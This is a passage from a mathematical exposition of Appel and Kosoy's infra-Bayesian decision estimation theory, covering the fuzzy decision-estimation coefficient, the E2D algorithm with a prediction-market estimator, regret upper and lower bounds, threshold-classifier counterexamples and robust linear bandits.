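At every arm other than i, the estimate is compatible with M_i and the distance is zero. At arm i, the closest distribution that M_i allows pays with probability 0.7, and its squared distance from the estimate is 1 − √0.3, or about 0.452. If the learner plays arm i with probability p_i, the average squared distance to M_i is 0.452 · p_i. Nature does best to put its weight on the model whose arm the learner plays least often. The learner's best choice is therefore to play all arms equally often, and the constraint then limits the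 total weight to Nε²/0.452. The coefficient at this estimate is

dec^f_ε(𝓗, M̄) = 0.7 · min(1, Nε²/0.452).

For N = 100 and ε = 0.05, nature can use a total weight of 0.55, and the coefficient is about 0.39. The offset form gives the same result. With equal probabilities, its value is 0.7 − 0.00452γ. The sum of this value and γε² = 0.0025γ is smallest at γ ≈ 155, where the offset value is zero and γε² is about 0.39.

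With a hard cutoff, the coefficient at this estimate would be zero for 100 arms, because the average squared distance to every model, 0.0045, exceeds 0.0025. It would remain zero up to 180 arms and jump to 0.7 at 181. The fuzzy DEC rises steadily over the same range.

An estimate that is closer to the models can give a larger coefficient. Suppose the estimate is that every arm pays with probability 0.07. The regret term falls to 0.63, but the squared distance at arm i falls to 0.25. Under equal probabilities, the average squared distance is then 0.0025, so nature can use its full weight and the coefficient is 0.63. For small ε, the same construction gives about 1.3ε√N. The coefficient of the class therefore shrinks no faster than ε, even though the coefficient at the estimate that no arm pays shrinks like ε².

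Learnability depends on whether the coefficient falls at least as fast as some power of ε as ε tends to zero. If there is one arm for every natural number, the coefficient does not fall. Whatever p is, nature can put full weight on the model of an arm that the learner almost never plays, so when the estimate is that no arm gives a reward, the coefficient is 0.7 for every ε.

The earlier block example, with 2^k arms in block k and a single rewarding arm that gives 1/k, lies in between. Suppose the estimate is that no arm gives a reward. The squared distance at the rewarding arm is then 1, because the two predictions have no outcome in common. For ε = 2^−10, block 20 has 1/ε² arms, so the learner plays at least one of them with probability at most ε². Nature can put full weight on that arm's model, which makes the coefficient at least 1/20. For ε = 2^−20, the same argument with block 40 gives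 a lower bound of 1/40. Squaring ε only halves this bound, so the coefficient falls more slowly than any power of ε.

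## An algorithm that achieves sub-linear regret

The fuzzy DEC measures the regret a learner must risk at a given estimate, but the learner still needs a way to form the estimate. Foster and colleagues' 2021 algorithm, Estimations to Decisions (E2D), combines an estimator, which turns past observations into a model, with a decision rule, which turns that model into a distribution over actions. Appel and Kosoy use the same structure for set-valued models. Their decision rule minimises the fuzzy DEC, and their estimator simulates a prediction market.

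### One round of E2D

Before the first round, the learner fixes the number of rounds T, a small failure probability δ and a bound β on the estimator's total error. Each round t then has four steps.

1. The estimator returns an estimate M̂_t, which predicts a distribution over observations for every action.
2. The learner computes the distribution over actions p_t that attains the minimum in the fuzzy DEC at M̂_t, with ε² = β/T and only the remaining models.
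3. The learner draws an action from p_t and passes the observation to the estimator.
4. For every model M, the learner adds up the expected squared distances E_{a∼p_k}[D²(M̂_k(a)→M(a))] over all rounds k so far. It removes M if the total exceeds β.

In the earlier class, M₁ guarantees 0.7 at arm 1 and M₂ guarantees 0.6 at arm 2. Suppose T = 10,000, β = 5.99, and the current estimate is that arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.5 and arm 2 with probability 0.3. The squared distance to M₁ is 0.021 at arm 1, and to M₂ it is 0.047 at arm 2. The learner minimizes the fuzzy DEC by playing arm 1 with probability 0.79, which gives a value of about 0.009.

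Foster and colleagues compare E2D with the certainty equivalence principle in control theory. A learner following this principle would treat the estimate as correct and play only arm 1, whereas E2D plays arm 2 about once in five rounds.

If the estimate stayed the same, M₁'s total would grow by 0.0167 per round and pass 5.99 in round 360. The learner would then remove M₁ and play only arm 2, much as the earlier switching rule did. It can calculate these totals without knowing nature's distributions, because they depend only on its own estimates and action probabilities.

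Foster and colleagues also describe a version of E2D that never removes models, which they find is enough for essentially all the applications they consider. Removing models can help when the models close to the estimate are much easier to handle than the class as a whole.

### Inaccuracy and optimism

An estimator needs two guarantees for E2D to work. Let θ_t(a) be the distribution nature actually uses for action a in round t, and let f_θt(a) be its expected reward. An inaccuracy bound β and an optimism bound α satisfy

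Σ_t E_{a∼p_t}[D²(M̂_t(a)→M(a))] ≤ β(T, δ),

Σ_t E_{a∼p_t}[f_M̂t(a) − f_θt(a)] ≤ α(T, δ),

each with probability at least 1 − δ. Both must hold for every model M in the class, every environment consistent with M and every algorithm that chooses the actions. The last requirement matters because E2D's own choices determine which data the estimator receives.

For ordinary models, the inaccuracy bound is enough. The true model is then the actual distribution, and expected rewards under two distributions at Hellinger distance D differ by at most √2·D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total overestimate is at most √(2Tβ), which is sub-linear if β is.

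This link fails for set-valued models. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 at some arm, the arm's actual reward is always 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The distance from the estimate to the model is zero, because the model allows 0.9. The estimator is therefore perfectly accurate relative to this model, but it overestimates the reward by 0.1 in every round.

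Such an estimate can cause linear regret. Suppose another true model guarantees 0.85 at a second arm. A learner that expects 0.9 from the first arm keeps playing it and earns 0.8 per round, which is 0.05 below the second model's benchmark. Its regret after 10,000 rounds is 500. The inaccuracy stays at zero throughout, because the second model does not constrain the first arm and the learner never plays the second arm.

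Averaging past outcomes does not solve the problem. Suppose a true model leaves an arm unconstrained, and nature sets its reward to 1 for 5,000 rounds and 0 for the next 5,000. A learner that keeps playing this arm and predicts the average of its past rewards will overestimate by 5,000/(5,000 + n) after n zero-reward rounds. These errors add up to about 3,470, and the total grows in proportion to T if nature always switches halfway through the T rounds.

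### The regret bound

Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 1 combines the two guarantees with the fuzzy DEC. If ε = √(β(T, δ)/T), then for every model M in the class,

REG(E2D, M, T) ≤ 2T · dec^f_ε(𝓗) + α(T, δ) + 2Tδ.

To derive it, fix a true model M and split the expected regret of round t into two parts:

V_M − E[f_θt(a)] = (V_M − E[f_M̂t(a)]) + E[f_M̂t(a) − f_θt(a)].

The last term is the estimate's optimism, and its sum over all rounds is at most α. For the term in parentheses, write c for dec^f_ε(𝓗). Because p_t minimises the fuzzy DEC, this term is at most c times the larger of 1 and E[D²(M̂_t(a)→M(a))]/ε². The larger of two non-negative numbers is at most their sum, so over T rounds these terms add up to at most

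c · (T + β/ε²) = 2cT,

because ε² is β/T. Each of the two guarantees fails with probability at most δ. A failure costs at most T, which adds no more than 2Tδ to the expected regret.

The derivation relies on the gradual cutoff in the fuzzy DEC. When the true model is far from the estimate, the regret in that round grows only in proportion to the squared distance between them, and β bounds the sum of these squared distances.

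The bound can be worked out for the earlier class of N arms, where model M_i guarantees 0.7 at arm i and leaves the others unconstrained. Suppose the estimate predicts a reward of 0.7 − g_i at arm i. If some g_i is zero or negative, the learner can play that arm and the regret term is at most zero. Otherwise, let the learner play arm i with probability proportional to 1/g_i², and let S be the sum of all the 1/g_i². The squared distance to M_i at arm i is at least g_i²/2, so every model has an average squared distance of at least 1/(2S). Nature's total weight is then at most 2ε²S, and never more than 1. The regret term is at most √(N/S) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The product of the two is largest when S = 1/(2ε²), which gives

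dec^f_ε(𝓗) ≤ ε√(2N).

For 100 arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the market estimator described below has β = 12.2 and α = 5,400. The three terms of Theorem 1 are then about 98,800, 5,400 and 2,000, so the regret is at most about 106,000, or 0.106 per round. With 100 million rounds and δ = 0.0001, the bound falls to 0.012 per round.

With so few arms, an adversarial bandit algorithm does better. Its regret is of order √(|𝒜| T), which is 10,000 for a million rounds. E2D's bound is larger partly because it contains √β, which accounts for the error in estimating the model. Foster, Golowich and Han found that such a term is necessary for some classes of ordinary models but not for others, and they left open how to tell which. E2D is more useful when there are too many actions to try separately, since its bound depends on the actions only through the coefficient and the estimator.

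### From the bound to an exponent

Corollary 1 turns Theorem 1 into a test for learnability. Suppose that, for some exponents p > 0, q > 0, r < 1 and s < 1,

- the coefficient dec^f_ε(𝓗) is of order ε^p or smaller,
- the optimism bound α(T, T^(−q)) is of order T^r or smaller,
- the inaccuracy bound β(T, T^(−q)) is of order T^s or smaller.

Then the regret of E2D is of order T to the power

max(1 − p(1 − s)/2, r, 1 − q).

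The exponent r comes from α, and 1 − q comes from 2Tδ with δ = T^(−q). The third exponent comes from T·ε^p, which is of order T^(1−p(1−s)/2) because ε = √(β/T) is of order T^(−(1−s)/2). All three exponents are below 1, so the class is learnable.

In a favourable case, the coefficient is of order ε, β grows logarithmically and α is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Setting p = 1, s = 0, r = 1/2 and q = 1/2 makes all three numbers 1/2, so the regret is also of order √T up to logarithmic factors. If the coefficient shrinks only like √ε, then p = 1/2 and the regret exponent rises to 3/4. If β also grows like √T, it rises to 7/8.

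### Estimation as a prediction market

For ordinary models, a standard estimator is Vovk's aggregating algorithm, also known as exponential weights. As *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) describes, the algorithm weights each model in proportion to the probability the model gave to the observations so far, and its estimate is the weighted average of the models. Its total logarithmic loss exceeds the true model's by at most ln|𝓗|. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the same algorithm to supply E2D with estimates.

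This method requires each model to assign a single probability to each observation, which a set-valued model does not do. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace the weighted average with a simulated prediction market, the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE).

In a prediction market, the prices of bets serve as forecasts. *On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (2024) studies a version in which the agents' total wealth stays constant and the market forecast is an average weighted by wealth. Agents who forecast well gain wealth, which gives them more influence over the price. Kosoy had already applied the idea to sets of distributions in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), where a countable set of gamblers bets on an infinite sequence of observations. Kosoy proved that the forecasts converge, a counterpart to a classical theorem about Bayesian learners.

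RUE has three kinds of bettor, each with its own account.

- Every model M has a bettor that starts with wealth 1/(2|𝓗|) and bets against any price outside M's set.
- A pessimistic bettor starts with almost half of the total wealth. It gains when the reward falls short of the market's prediction.
- A uniform bettor starts with a tiny amount and bets that all observations are equally likely.

The uniform bettor keeps every observation's price above zero, which prevents division by zero when the bets pay out. Its starting wealth can be arbitrarily small.

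Let ζ(B) be the current wealth of bettor B, and let M_B be its model. For each action a, the market's estimate M̂(a) is the distribution μ that minimises

Σ_B ζ(B) · 2D²(μ→M_B(a)) + ζ(pessimist) · η · E_μ[r(a, o)],

where the sum covers every bettor except the pessimist. The number η is √(ln 2/T), or 1/2 if that is smaller. Richer bettors pull the price more strongly towards their sets, and the pessimist pulls it slightly towards outcomes with low rewards.

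After the learner plays a and observes o, each account changes by a factor. For a bettor with model M_B, let μ_B be the distribution in M_B(a) that is closest to the estimate. The factors are

- √(μ_B(o)/M̂(a)(o)) + D²(M̂(a)→M_B(a)) for a bettor with a model,
- 1 + η · (E_M̂(a)[r] − r(a, o)) for the pessimist, where E_M̂(a)[r] is the reward the market predicted.

If the estimate lies in a bettor's set, then μ_B equals the estimate and the factor is 1, so the bettor neither gains nor loses.

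### One update with numbers

Suppose a single arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, and T is 10,000, so η is about 0.0083. Under one model, the probability of a reward of 1 is at least 0.7, and under another it is exactly 0.5. Their bettors each start with 0.25, the pessimist starts with 0.5, and the uniform bettor's share is small enough to ignore.

Without the pessimist, the price that minimises the sum would be 0.602. The pessimist lowers it to 0.598. The accounts then change as follows.

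| Bettor | Before | If the arm pays | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 0.7" | 0.2500 | 0.2719 | 0.2174 |
| "Exactly 0.5" | 0.2500 | 0.2298 | 0.2801 |
| Pessimist | 0.5000 | 0.4983 | 0.5025 |
| Total | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

For example, if the arm pays, the factor for "at least 0.7" is √(0.7/0.598) + 0.006, or about 1.088. If the true probability is 0.7, this bettor gains about 2.2% per round on average at these prices, and the other model's bettor loses about 2%.

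The total stays at 1 because the market sets its price by minimizing the weighted sum. At the minimum, shifting the estimate slightly away from any one observation produces zero first-order change in the sum. Each bettor contributes its wealth times (its factor minus 1) to this change, so the gains and losses cancel whichever observation occurs.

The announcement of Appel and Kosoy's paper, *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, describes the principle as making the bettors bet against one another so that none can earn an unbounded amount. It notes that Garrabrant induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, relies on the same principle.

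### Why conserved wealth limits the errors

No bettor can ever hold more than the total wealth of 1. A model's bettor starts with 1/(2|𝓗|), so the product of its factors over all rounds is at most 2|𝓗|. If X_t is its factor in round t, then

ln X₁ + … + ln X_T ≤ ln(2|𝓗|).

If the model is true, its bettor makes money whenever the estimate lies outside the model's set. To see how much, consider the average of 1/X_t. Leaving out the squared distance from the factor can only increase 1/X_t, so it is at most √(M̂(a)(o)/μ_B(o)). If nature draws the observation from μ_B, the average of this ratio is

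Σ_o √(M̂(a)(o) · μ_B(o)) = 1 − D²(M̂(a)→M(a)).

Nature cannot raise the average by using another distribution in M(a). M(a) is convex, so it contains the line segment from μ_B to nature's distribution. Since μ_B is the point in M(a) closest to the estimate, moving along that segment cannot reduce the distance. So the derivative of the squared distance at μ_B in that direction is nonnegative, which gives the required inequality. The argument therefore holds even if nature changes its distribution in every round.

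The remaining step deals with luck. Divide each 1/X_t by its expected value given the past, and multiply the results over all rounds. This product has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and using −ln(1 − x) ≥ x gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ln X₁ + … + ln X_T ≥ Σ_t E_{a∼p_t}[D²(M̂_t(a)→M(a))] − ln(1/δ).

The left-hand side is at most ln(2|𝓗|), so the total squared distance is at most ln(2|𝓗|/δ).

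The same reasoning limits total optimism, the sum of x_t over all rounds, where x_t is the predicted reward minus the actual reward in round t. The pessimist starts with half of the wealth and can at most double it. Since ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z² for z between −1/2 and 1/2, the sum is at most ln 2/η + Tη, which equals 2√(T ln 2) for η = √(ln 2/T). Replacing the actual rewards and actions with their expectations adds a random error term, which the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds.

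These are the two parts of Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 2. In the limit where the uniform bettor's starting wealth tends to zero, and for T above 2, RUE satisfies

β(T, δ) ≤ ln(2|𝓗|/δ),

α(T, δ) ≤ √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With 100 models and δ = 0.001, β is 12.2 however many rounds there are. The expected squared distance to a true model can exceed 0.01 in at most 1,220 rounds. A million models would raise β only to 21.4. For ordinary models, the corresponding bound for Vovk's algorithm is ln(|𝓗|/δ) on the same scale, so handling sets adds only ln 2, or about 0.7, which comes from giving half of the starting wealth to the pessimist.

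The pessimist also resolves the problem of the arm that pays 0.8 while the market predicts 0.9. A bettor whose false model fixes the reward at 0.9 may hold the price up for a while. With T = 10,000, the pessimist's wealth grows by a factor of about 1.00083 each round while the price stays up, so it would double in 833 rounds. The pessimist would then hold more than all the wealth in the market, which is impossible, so the price has to fall sooner.

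The announcement explains that the market's predictions are "not too optimistic" relative to the true environment, which need not be hostile. The predictions can also be too low. Suppose the only bettors are the pessimist and the model that guarantees 0.7, each with half of the wealth. The market then prices an arm that pays 0 or 1 at about 0.697 from the start, even if the arm pays 80% of the time. Such underestimates do not count against α, which limits only how far predictions exceed the rewards.

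### Infinite classes

RUE uses one bettor per model, and ln|𝓗| is infinite for an infinite class. The usual remedy replaces the class with a finite set of representatives. Let the covering number 𝒩(𝓗, ρ) be the smallest number of models in 𝓗 such that every model in the class lies within Hellinger distance ρ of one of them at every action. The distance between two sets is the larger of the two one-sided distances.

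Running RUE on the representatives alone would not work, because a representative may be false even when a model close to it is true. If the robot's kitchen succeeds with probability 0.700 and the nearest representative requires at least 0.701, that representative's bettor has no guarantee of profit. Appel and Kosoy solve this by fattening each representative N into a larger model,

N′(a) = {μ : D(μ→N(a)) ≤ ρ}.

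If M is within ρ of N, then N′ contains every distribution that M allows. So if M is true, N′ is also true, and Theorem 2 applies to it. This step doesn't work for ordinary models, because fattening a single distribution turns it into a set. Foster and colleagues' bound for infinite classes of ordinary models instead assumes a limit on the models' probability densities.

Fattening makes the estimates slightly less precise. Every distribution in N′(a) lies within 2ρ of M(a), so the squared distance from the estimate to M is at most twice its squared distance to N′ plus 8ρ². If the set of observations is finite, this gives Proposition 5:

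β(T, δ) ≤ min over ρ > 0 of { 2 ln(2𝒩(𝓗, ρ)/δ) + 8Tρ² }.

The optimism bound stays the same, because the pessimist's argument does not involve the number of models.

For example, suppose each of the robot's models gives one lower bound for the hall's success probability and another for the kitchen's, and each bound can be any number from 0 to 1. For a million rounds, the best ρ is about 0.0005. About 1,100 values per route then cover the range, so there are about 1.2 million representatives. With δ = 0.001, β is about 45. A hundred times as many rounds would require a hundred times as many representatives, but β would rise only to about 54.

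The Minkowski–Bouligand dimension describes how fast the covering number grows:

dim(𝓗) = limsup of ln 𝒩(𝓗, ρ)/ln(1/ρ) as ρ → 0.

The dimension is 2 for the robot's class, because the models have two free parameters. If the dimension is finite, β is of order ln(1/δ) + dim(𝓗) · ln T, so the exponent s in Corollary 1 can be any positive number, however small.

Some larger classes also satisfy the corollary. If ln 𝒩(𝓗, ρ) grows like ρ^(−k), the best choice of ρ is of order T^(−1/(k+2)), and β is of order T^(k/(k+2)). With a coefficient of order ε, the regret exponent becomes (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is 2/3 for k = 1 and approaches 1 as k increases. For robust MDPs, whose full class is infinite-dimensional, Appel and Kosoy build a separate estimator based on the same market principle.

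### What a computer can do

RUE is computable when the sets of observations and models are finite. The market's price minimises a convex function, because the squared Hellinger distance to a convex set is convex in the estimate. Finding each bettor's closest distribution is also a convex problem, and in convex problems every local minimum is a global minimum.

The decision step is manageable if there are also few actions. By Proposition 1, the fuzzy DEC equals the minimum over γ of an expression containing the offset DEC. For each fixed γ, the learner can find the best distribution over actions by solving a linear programme, so it can search over the single number γ.

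Neither step is efficient in general. RUE has to update an account for every model in every round, and the number of models can be enormous even when β is small. For example, with ten arms, an unknown lower bound for each, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is only about 150, but the cover contains about 10^27 models. The decision step needs a prediction for every action, and the robot's episodic problem has 2^50 deterministic policies alone.

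E2D with RUE therefore does not meet Kosoy and Pathak's polynomial-time standard when the number of models grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Appel and Kosoy state that they do not address computational efficiency, so their upper bounds cover only the number of rounds a learner needs, not the computation time per round.

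## When no algorithm achieves sub-linear regret

By Corollary 1, a class is learnable if its fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. Conversely, Appel and Kosoy prove that no algorithm has power-law regret if the fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

### The lower bound

Proposition 3 concerns an exponent p between 0 and 1 for which dec^f_ε(𝓗)/ε^p tends to infinity as ε tends to 0. Let

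η = (T ln T)^(−1/(2(1−p))).

For large enough T, every algorithm's worst-case regret is then at least

T · (dec^f_η(𝓗) − 28.3 · η^p),

where 28.3 stands for 2√200. Since the coefficient is eventually much larger than η^p, the regret is at least of order T · dec^f_η(𝓗).

The proof builds an environment to suit the algorithm. Let M̄ be the estimate with the largest coefficient at η, and write c for that coefficient. By Proposition 2, M̄ can be an estimate with one distribution per action, so it can also serve as an environment. Suppose the algorithm runs for T rounds in this environment, and let p̄ be its average distribution over actions. The minimum in the fuzzy DEC ranges over all distributions, including p̄, so there are weights w on the models with

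Σ_M w(M) · (V_M − E_{a∼p̄}[f_M̄(a)]) ≥ c,

Σ_M w(M) · E_{a∼p̄}[D²(M̄(a)→M(a))] ≤ η².

For each model M, nature now chooses the environment θ_M that responds to every action a with the distribution in M(a) closest to the estimate M̄(a), so θ_M is consistent with M. If the learner's actions and rewards in θ_M were exactly as in M̄, its regret against M would be T · (V_M − E_{a∼p̄}[f_M̄(a)]). When the weights w sum to 1, the weighted average of this regret over the models is at least cT.

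The learner can do better than this in two ways. Its actions may yield more reward in θ_M than in M̄, but by at most √2 times the Hellinger distance between the two distributions. It may also detect that it is not in M̄ and change its actions, which gains at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over complete histories. This distance is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A lemma by Foster and colleagues bounds the squared Hellinger distance between these history distributions by 100 T ln T times the average squared Hellinger distance in a single round, measured at the actions in p̄.

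The average regret per round is therefore at least

c − √2 · η − √(200 T ln T) · η.

The definition of η makes √(T ln T) · η equal to η^p, so the two corrections total at most 28.3 · η^p. At least one model has regret as large as the average. If the weights add up to λ < 1, rescaling them to sum to 1 divides c by λ but divides the corrections only by √λ, which makes the bound larger once c is well above η^p.

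Corollary 2 follows by choosing p small enough. Suppose dec^f_ε(𝓗)/ε^p tends to infinity for every p > 0. To rule out regret of order T^0.9, p = 0.1 is small enough. The coefficient at η is eventually larger than η^0.1, so the regret is at least of order T · η^0.1, which is T^0.944 up to a logarithmic factor. For a general exponent q < 1, any positive p below (2 − 2q)/(3 − 2q) shows that every algorithm's worst-case regret grows faster than T^q, even if the algorithm knows T.

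### How far apart the bounds are

For a coefficient of order ε^s, the upper bound on regret has exponent 1 − s/2, ignoring estimation errors. Proposition 3 requires p > s and gives the exponent 1 − s/(2(1 − p)), which approaches 1 − s/(2(1 − s)) from below as p approaches s. Appel and Kosoy compare three cases. The last column adds Foster, Golowich and Han's lower bound for ordinary models whose constrained DEC shrinks at the same rate.

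| Coefficient | Upper exponent | Lower exponent, set-valued models | Lower exponent, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1/2 | none | 1/2 |
| ε^(1/2) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| ε^(1/3) | 5/6 | 3/4 | 5/6 |

The set-valued exponent reaches zero at s = 2/3, where the upper exponent is still 2/3. For coefficients that shrink at this rate or faster, Proposition 3 gives no useful information about regret.

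The bound for ordinary models is stronger because it uses the coefficient at a radius of about 1/√T, which is larger than η. Foster, Golowich and Han explain that 1/√T is the largest radius at which, for any algorithm, the histories under some pair of models differ in total variation by at most a small constant, such as 1/4. The learner then confuses the two models with constant probability. This is enough for ordinary models because no action has an expected reward above V_M, so nothing can offset the regret from the runs where the learner confuses the models. But in θ_M, some actions may have an expected reward above V_M. Appel and Kosoy's proof therefore subtracts everything the learner could gain by noticing the difference, and the amount subtracted has to be smaller than the coefficient.

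An improvement would have to come mainly from the lower bound. Lipschitz bandits on a square are ordinary models with a coefficient of order ε^(1/2), and their regret is at least of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, so an upper bound that depends only on the coefficient cannot have an exponent below 3/4 in the second row.

### The class with 2^k arms in block k

The earlier block example, where the single rewarding arm pays 1/k if it is in block k, is unlearnable because its best possible regret is of order T/log T. The coefficient gives the same answer. At the estimate that no arm pays, it was at least 1/20 for ε = 2^−10. For general ε, the same argument applies to the first block with at least 1/ε² arms. Its number k is 2 log₂(1/ε), rounded up, and the coefficient is at least 1/k, so

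dec^f_ε(𝓗) ≥ 1/(2 log₂(1/ε) + 1).

Divided by any positive power of ε, this tends to infinity, so Corollary 2 applies.

With p = 1/2, η is 1/(T ln T), and Proposition 3 gives a lower bound of order T/log T, which is the right rate here. After 2^20 rounds, the coefficient is at least 1/48, or 0.0208, and the correction is 0.0074, so the regret is at least 14,000. The direct calculation gave a best possible value between 25,000 and 55,000.

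### Coefficients that alternate between rates

Appel and Kosoy's two corollaries leave some classes undecided, although the paper's abstract describes the bounds as sufficient to "fully characterize power-law learnability". Corollary 1 requires the coefficient to be of order ε^p for all small ε, and Corollary 2 requires it to be much larger than every power of ε for all small ε. A coefficient that alternates between the two as ε shrinks satisfies neither condition.

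One such class keeps only blocks 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on from the example above, where each number is 2 to the power of the one before. For every remaining block k, the coefficient is still at least 1/k at ε = 2^(−k/2). At ε = 2^(−k), it has fallen to order √ε because the next block's rewards are only 2^(−k). The calculation is much the same as for the class of N arms.

The regret also alternates. Over T = 2^32 rounds, a learner can try all 65,556 arms in the first three blocks. Its regret is then at most about 4,100 if one of these arms gives a reward, and at most T/65,536 = √T otherwise. Over T = 2^65,535 rounds, block 65,536 has twice as many arms as there are rounds, so every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least T/131,072.

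This class is unlearnable, because the definition requires one power law to hold for all large T. So is every class with an alternating coefficient. Appel and Kosoy do not state this, but it follows from their proof, which treats each T separately. Suppose that, for every p > 0, dec^f_ε(𝓗)/ε^p is unbounded as ε tends to 0. A larger ε never lowers the coefficient, since it gives nature more choice of weights, and the values of η for T and T + 1 become almost equal as T grows. The ratio is therefore also unbounded along some sequence of these values of η. At the corresponding values of T, the regret exceeds any fixed multiple of T^q, if p is chosen small enough for the given q.

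So a class is unlearnable whenever its coefficient is not of order ε^p for any p > 0. The stronger condition in Corollary 2 is needed only to conclude that the regret outgrows T^q at all large T, not just at infinitely many T.

### A small coefficient without learnability

Corollary 1 also requires an estimator with sub-linear error, as Appel and Kosoy state in the body of their paper. Threshold classifiers show that a small coefficient is not enough without such an estimator. The derivation below uses their definitions and first two propositions, but the result is not in their paper.

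This example uses the earlier robust formulation of online classification, with N points in a row and the N + 1 threshold rules on them. The learner plays a predictor g. Under the model M_f, the rule f labels every point correctly. A correct prediction earns 1, which is also every model's maximin value.

By Proposition 2, it is enough to consider estimates M̄ with one distribution over labelled points for each predictor g. Let e_g(f) be the probability, under M̄(g), that f mislabels the point. The regret term for g is then e_g(g), the error that the estimate predicts for g itself. The closest distribution in M_f(g) is M̄(g) conditioned on f being right, so the squared distance is

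D²(M̄(g)→M_f(g)) = 1 − √(1 − e_g(f)) ≥ e_g(f)/2.

Suppose first that nature announces a probability distribution w over the rules before the learner moves. The learner can play the weighted majority vote, which gives each point the label with more weight behind it. Whenever this predictor g is wrong, rules with at least half of the weight are wrong too, so

e_g(g) ≤ 2 · Σ_f w(f) · e_g(f).

This holds for every w. There are finitely many predictors and rules, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the learner does not need the announcement. Some single distribution p over predictors satisfies, for every rule f,

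E_{g∼p}[e_g(g)] ≤ 2 · E_{g∼p}[e_g(f)] ≤ 4 · E_{g∼p}[D²(M̄(g)→M_f(g))].

The offset DEC at γ = 4 is therefore at most zero, and Proposition 1 gives

dec^f_ε(𝓗) ≤ 4ε².

The number of points does not appear in this bound. The argument also doesn't use any property of thresholds, so the bound holds for every finite class of binary classifiers, whatever its Littlestone dimension.

The regret does depend on N. Nature can halve the set of thresholds for at least ⌊log₂ N⌋ rounds, so by the earlier coin-toss argument the worst-case regret is at least

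½ · min(T, ⌊log₂ N⌋).

With N = 2^1,000, every algorithm makes at least 500 mistakes on average in 1,000 rounds under some threshold, although the coefficient is at most 4ε². The factor ½ allows for learners that randomise. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) proves that the smallest expected number of mistakes such learners can guarantee is given by a probabilistic version of the Littlestone dimension.

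For any fixed N, the class is still learnable, because the number of mistakes stops growing. Since ε² = β/T, the term 2T · dec^f_ε(𝓗) in the regret bound of Theorem 1 is at most 8β here. For the market estimator RUE, β is at most ln(2(N + 1)/δ), so the bound depends on the number of points only through the estimator's β.

### One unlearnable class

Combining these classes gives a single unlearnable class with a small coefficient. Let block k contain 2^k points, for each k ≥ 1. Each model is defined by a block and a threshold on it, and allows every distribution for which the point lies in that block and the threshold labels it correctly. For any T, nature can use block T and halve the set of remaining thresholds in every round, so the worst-case regret is at least T/2.

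The coefficient of this class is at most 8ε². For a model M, let m_g(M) be the probability, under M̄(g), of an observation that M forbids, either because the point is in another block or because the threshold mislabels it. The squared distance is at least m_g(M)/2, as before. It is therefore enough to find a distribution p over predictors for which

E_{g∼p}[e_g(g)] ≤ 4 · E_{g∼p}[m_g(M)] for every model M.

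How the learner finds p depends on where the estimate places the points.

- For some predictor g, no block has more than 3/4 of the probability under M̄(g). Every model then forbids at least 1/4 of it, and the learner can play g, since an error probability is never above 1.
- Every predictor has a block with more than 3/4 of the probability, but two predictors have different ones. The learner plays each of these two half the time. Every model forbids more than 3/4 of the probability for at least one of them, which is more than 3/8 on average.
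- All predictors have more than 3/4 of the probability in the same block. Models for other blocks forbid more than 3/4 of it whatever the learner plays. The models for this block are finite in number, so the majority vote and the minimax theorem work as before. If the point falls outside the block, all of these models forbid the observation.

The class therefore passes the test on the coefficient with exponent 2, but no algorithm achieves sub-linear regret on it. By Corollary 1, this also means that no estimator for this class can keep both inaccuracy and optimism within bounds that grow like a power of T with exponent below 1.

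### What the coefficient leaves out

In the threshold class, the majority vote keeps the learner's risk small in every round. The learner incurs regret because it must revise its estimate repeatedly, since each label rules out only half of the remaining thresholds.

Ordinary models have the same gap between upper and lower bounds. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* suggests that it arises because lower bounds based on the DEC essentially generalise Le Cam's two-point method, which is based on how hard it is to distinguish two hypotheses. Fano's method uses m hypotheses, and its bounds include a term ln m for the difficulty of finding the right one. The paper combines the two methods to close the gap, up to polynomial factors, for convex classes of ordinary models.

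Foster and colleagues already included the condition on estimation in their 2021 theorem on learnability. For a convex class of ordinary models that satisfies some technical conditions, they assume that the estimation complexity grows no faster than T^q for some q < 1, up to logarithmic factors. Power-law regret is then possible if the offset DEC falls at least as fast as some power of 1/γ, and impossible if it falls more slowly than every power. The impossibility half needs no assumption about estimation, and neither does Corollary 2.

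They also prove a version with a weaker condition, in which the learner does not need to estimate the whole model if a small set of actions contains a nearly optimal one for every model in the class. For a bandit with A arms, this makes the estimation term ln A, whereas estimating the reward distributions makes it of order A. Appel and Kosoy prove no counterpart for set-valued models. If a class has a small coefficient but no known estimator with sub-linear error, their theorems do not determine whether it is learnable.

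## Two learnable classes: robust linear bandits and finite robust Markov decision processes

Corollary 1 reduces learnability to two bounds, one on the fuzzy DEC and one on the errors of an estimator. Appel and Kosoy prove both bounds for two classes that can have too many actions to try one by one. The classes are robust linear bandits, where linear equations define the sets, and finite robust MDPs, where the learner moves through finitely many states. In both cases, regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

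### Sets defined by linear equations

Kosoy introduced robust linear bandits in the 2024 thesis, under the name of linear imprecise bandits. Each hypothesis is a vector z in a space of dimension Z. A known function F takes an action a, a hypothesis z and a distribution μ over observations, and returns W numbers. F is linear in z and linear in μ. The model for z is

a ↦ {μ : F(a, z, μ) = 0},

so each action's set contains the distributions that satisfy W linear equations.

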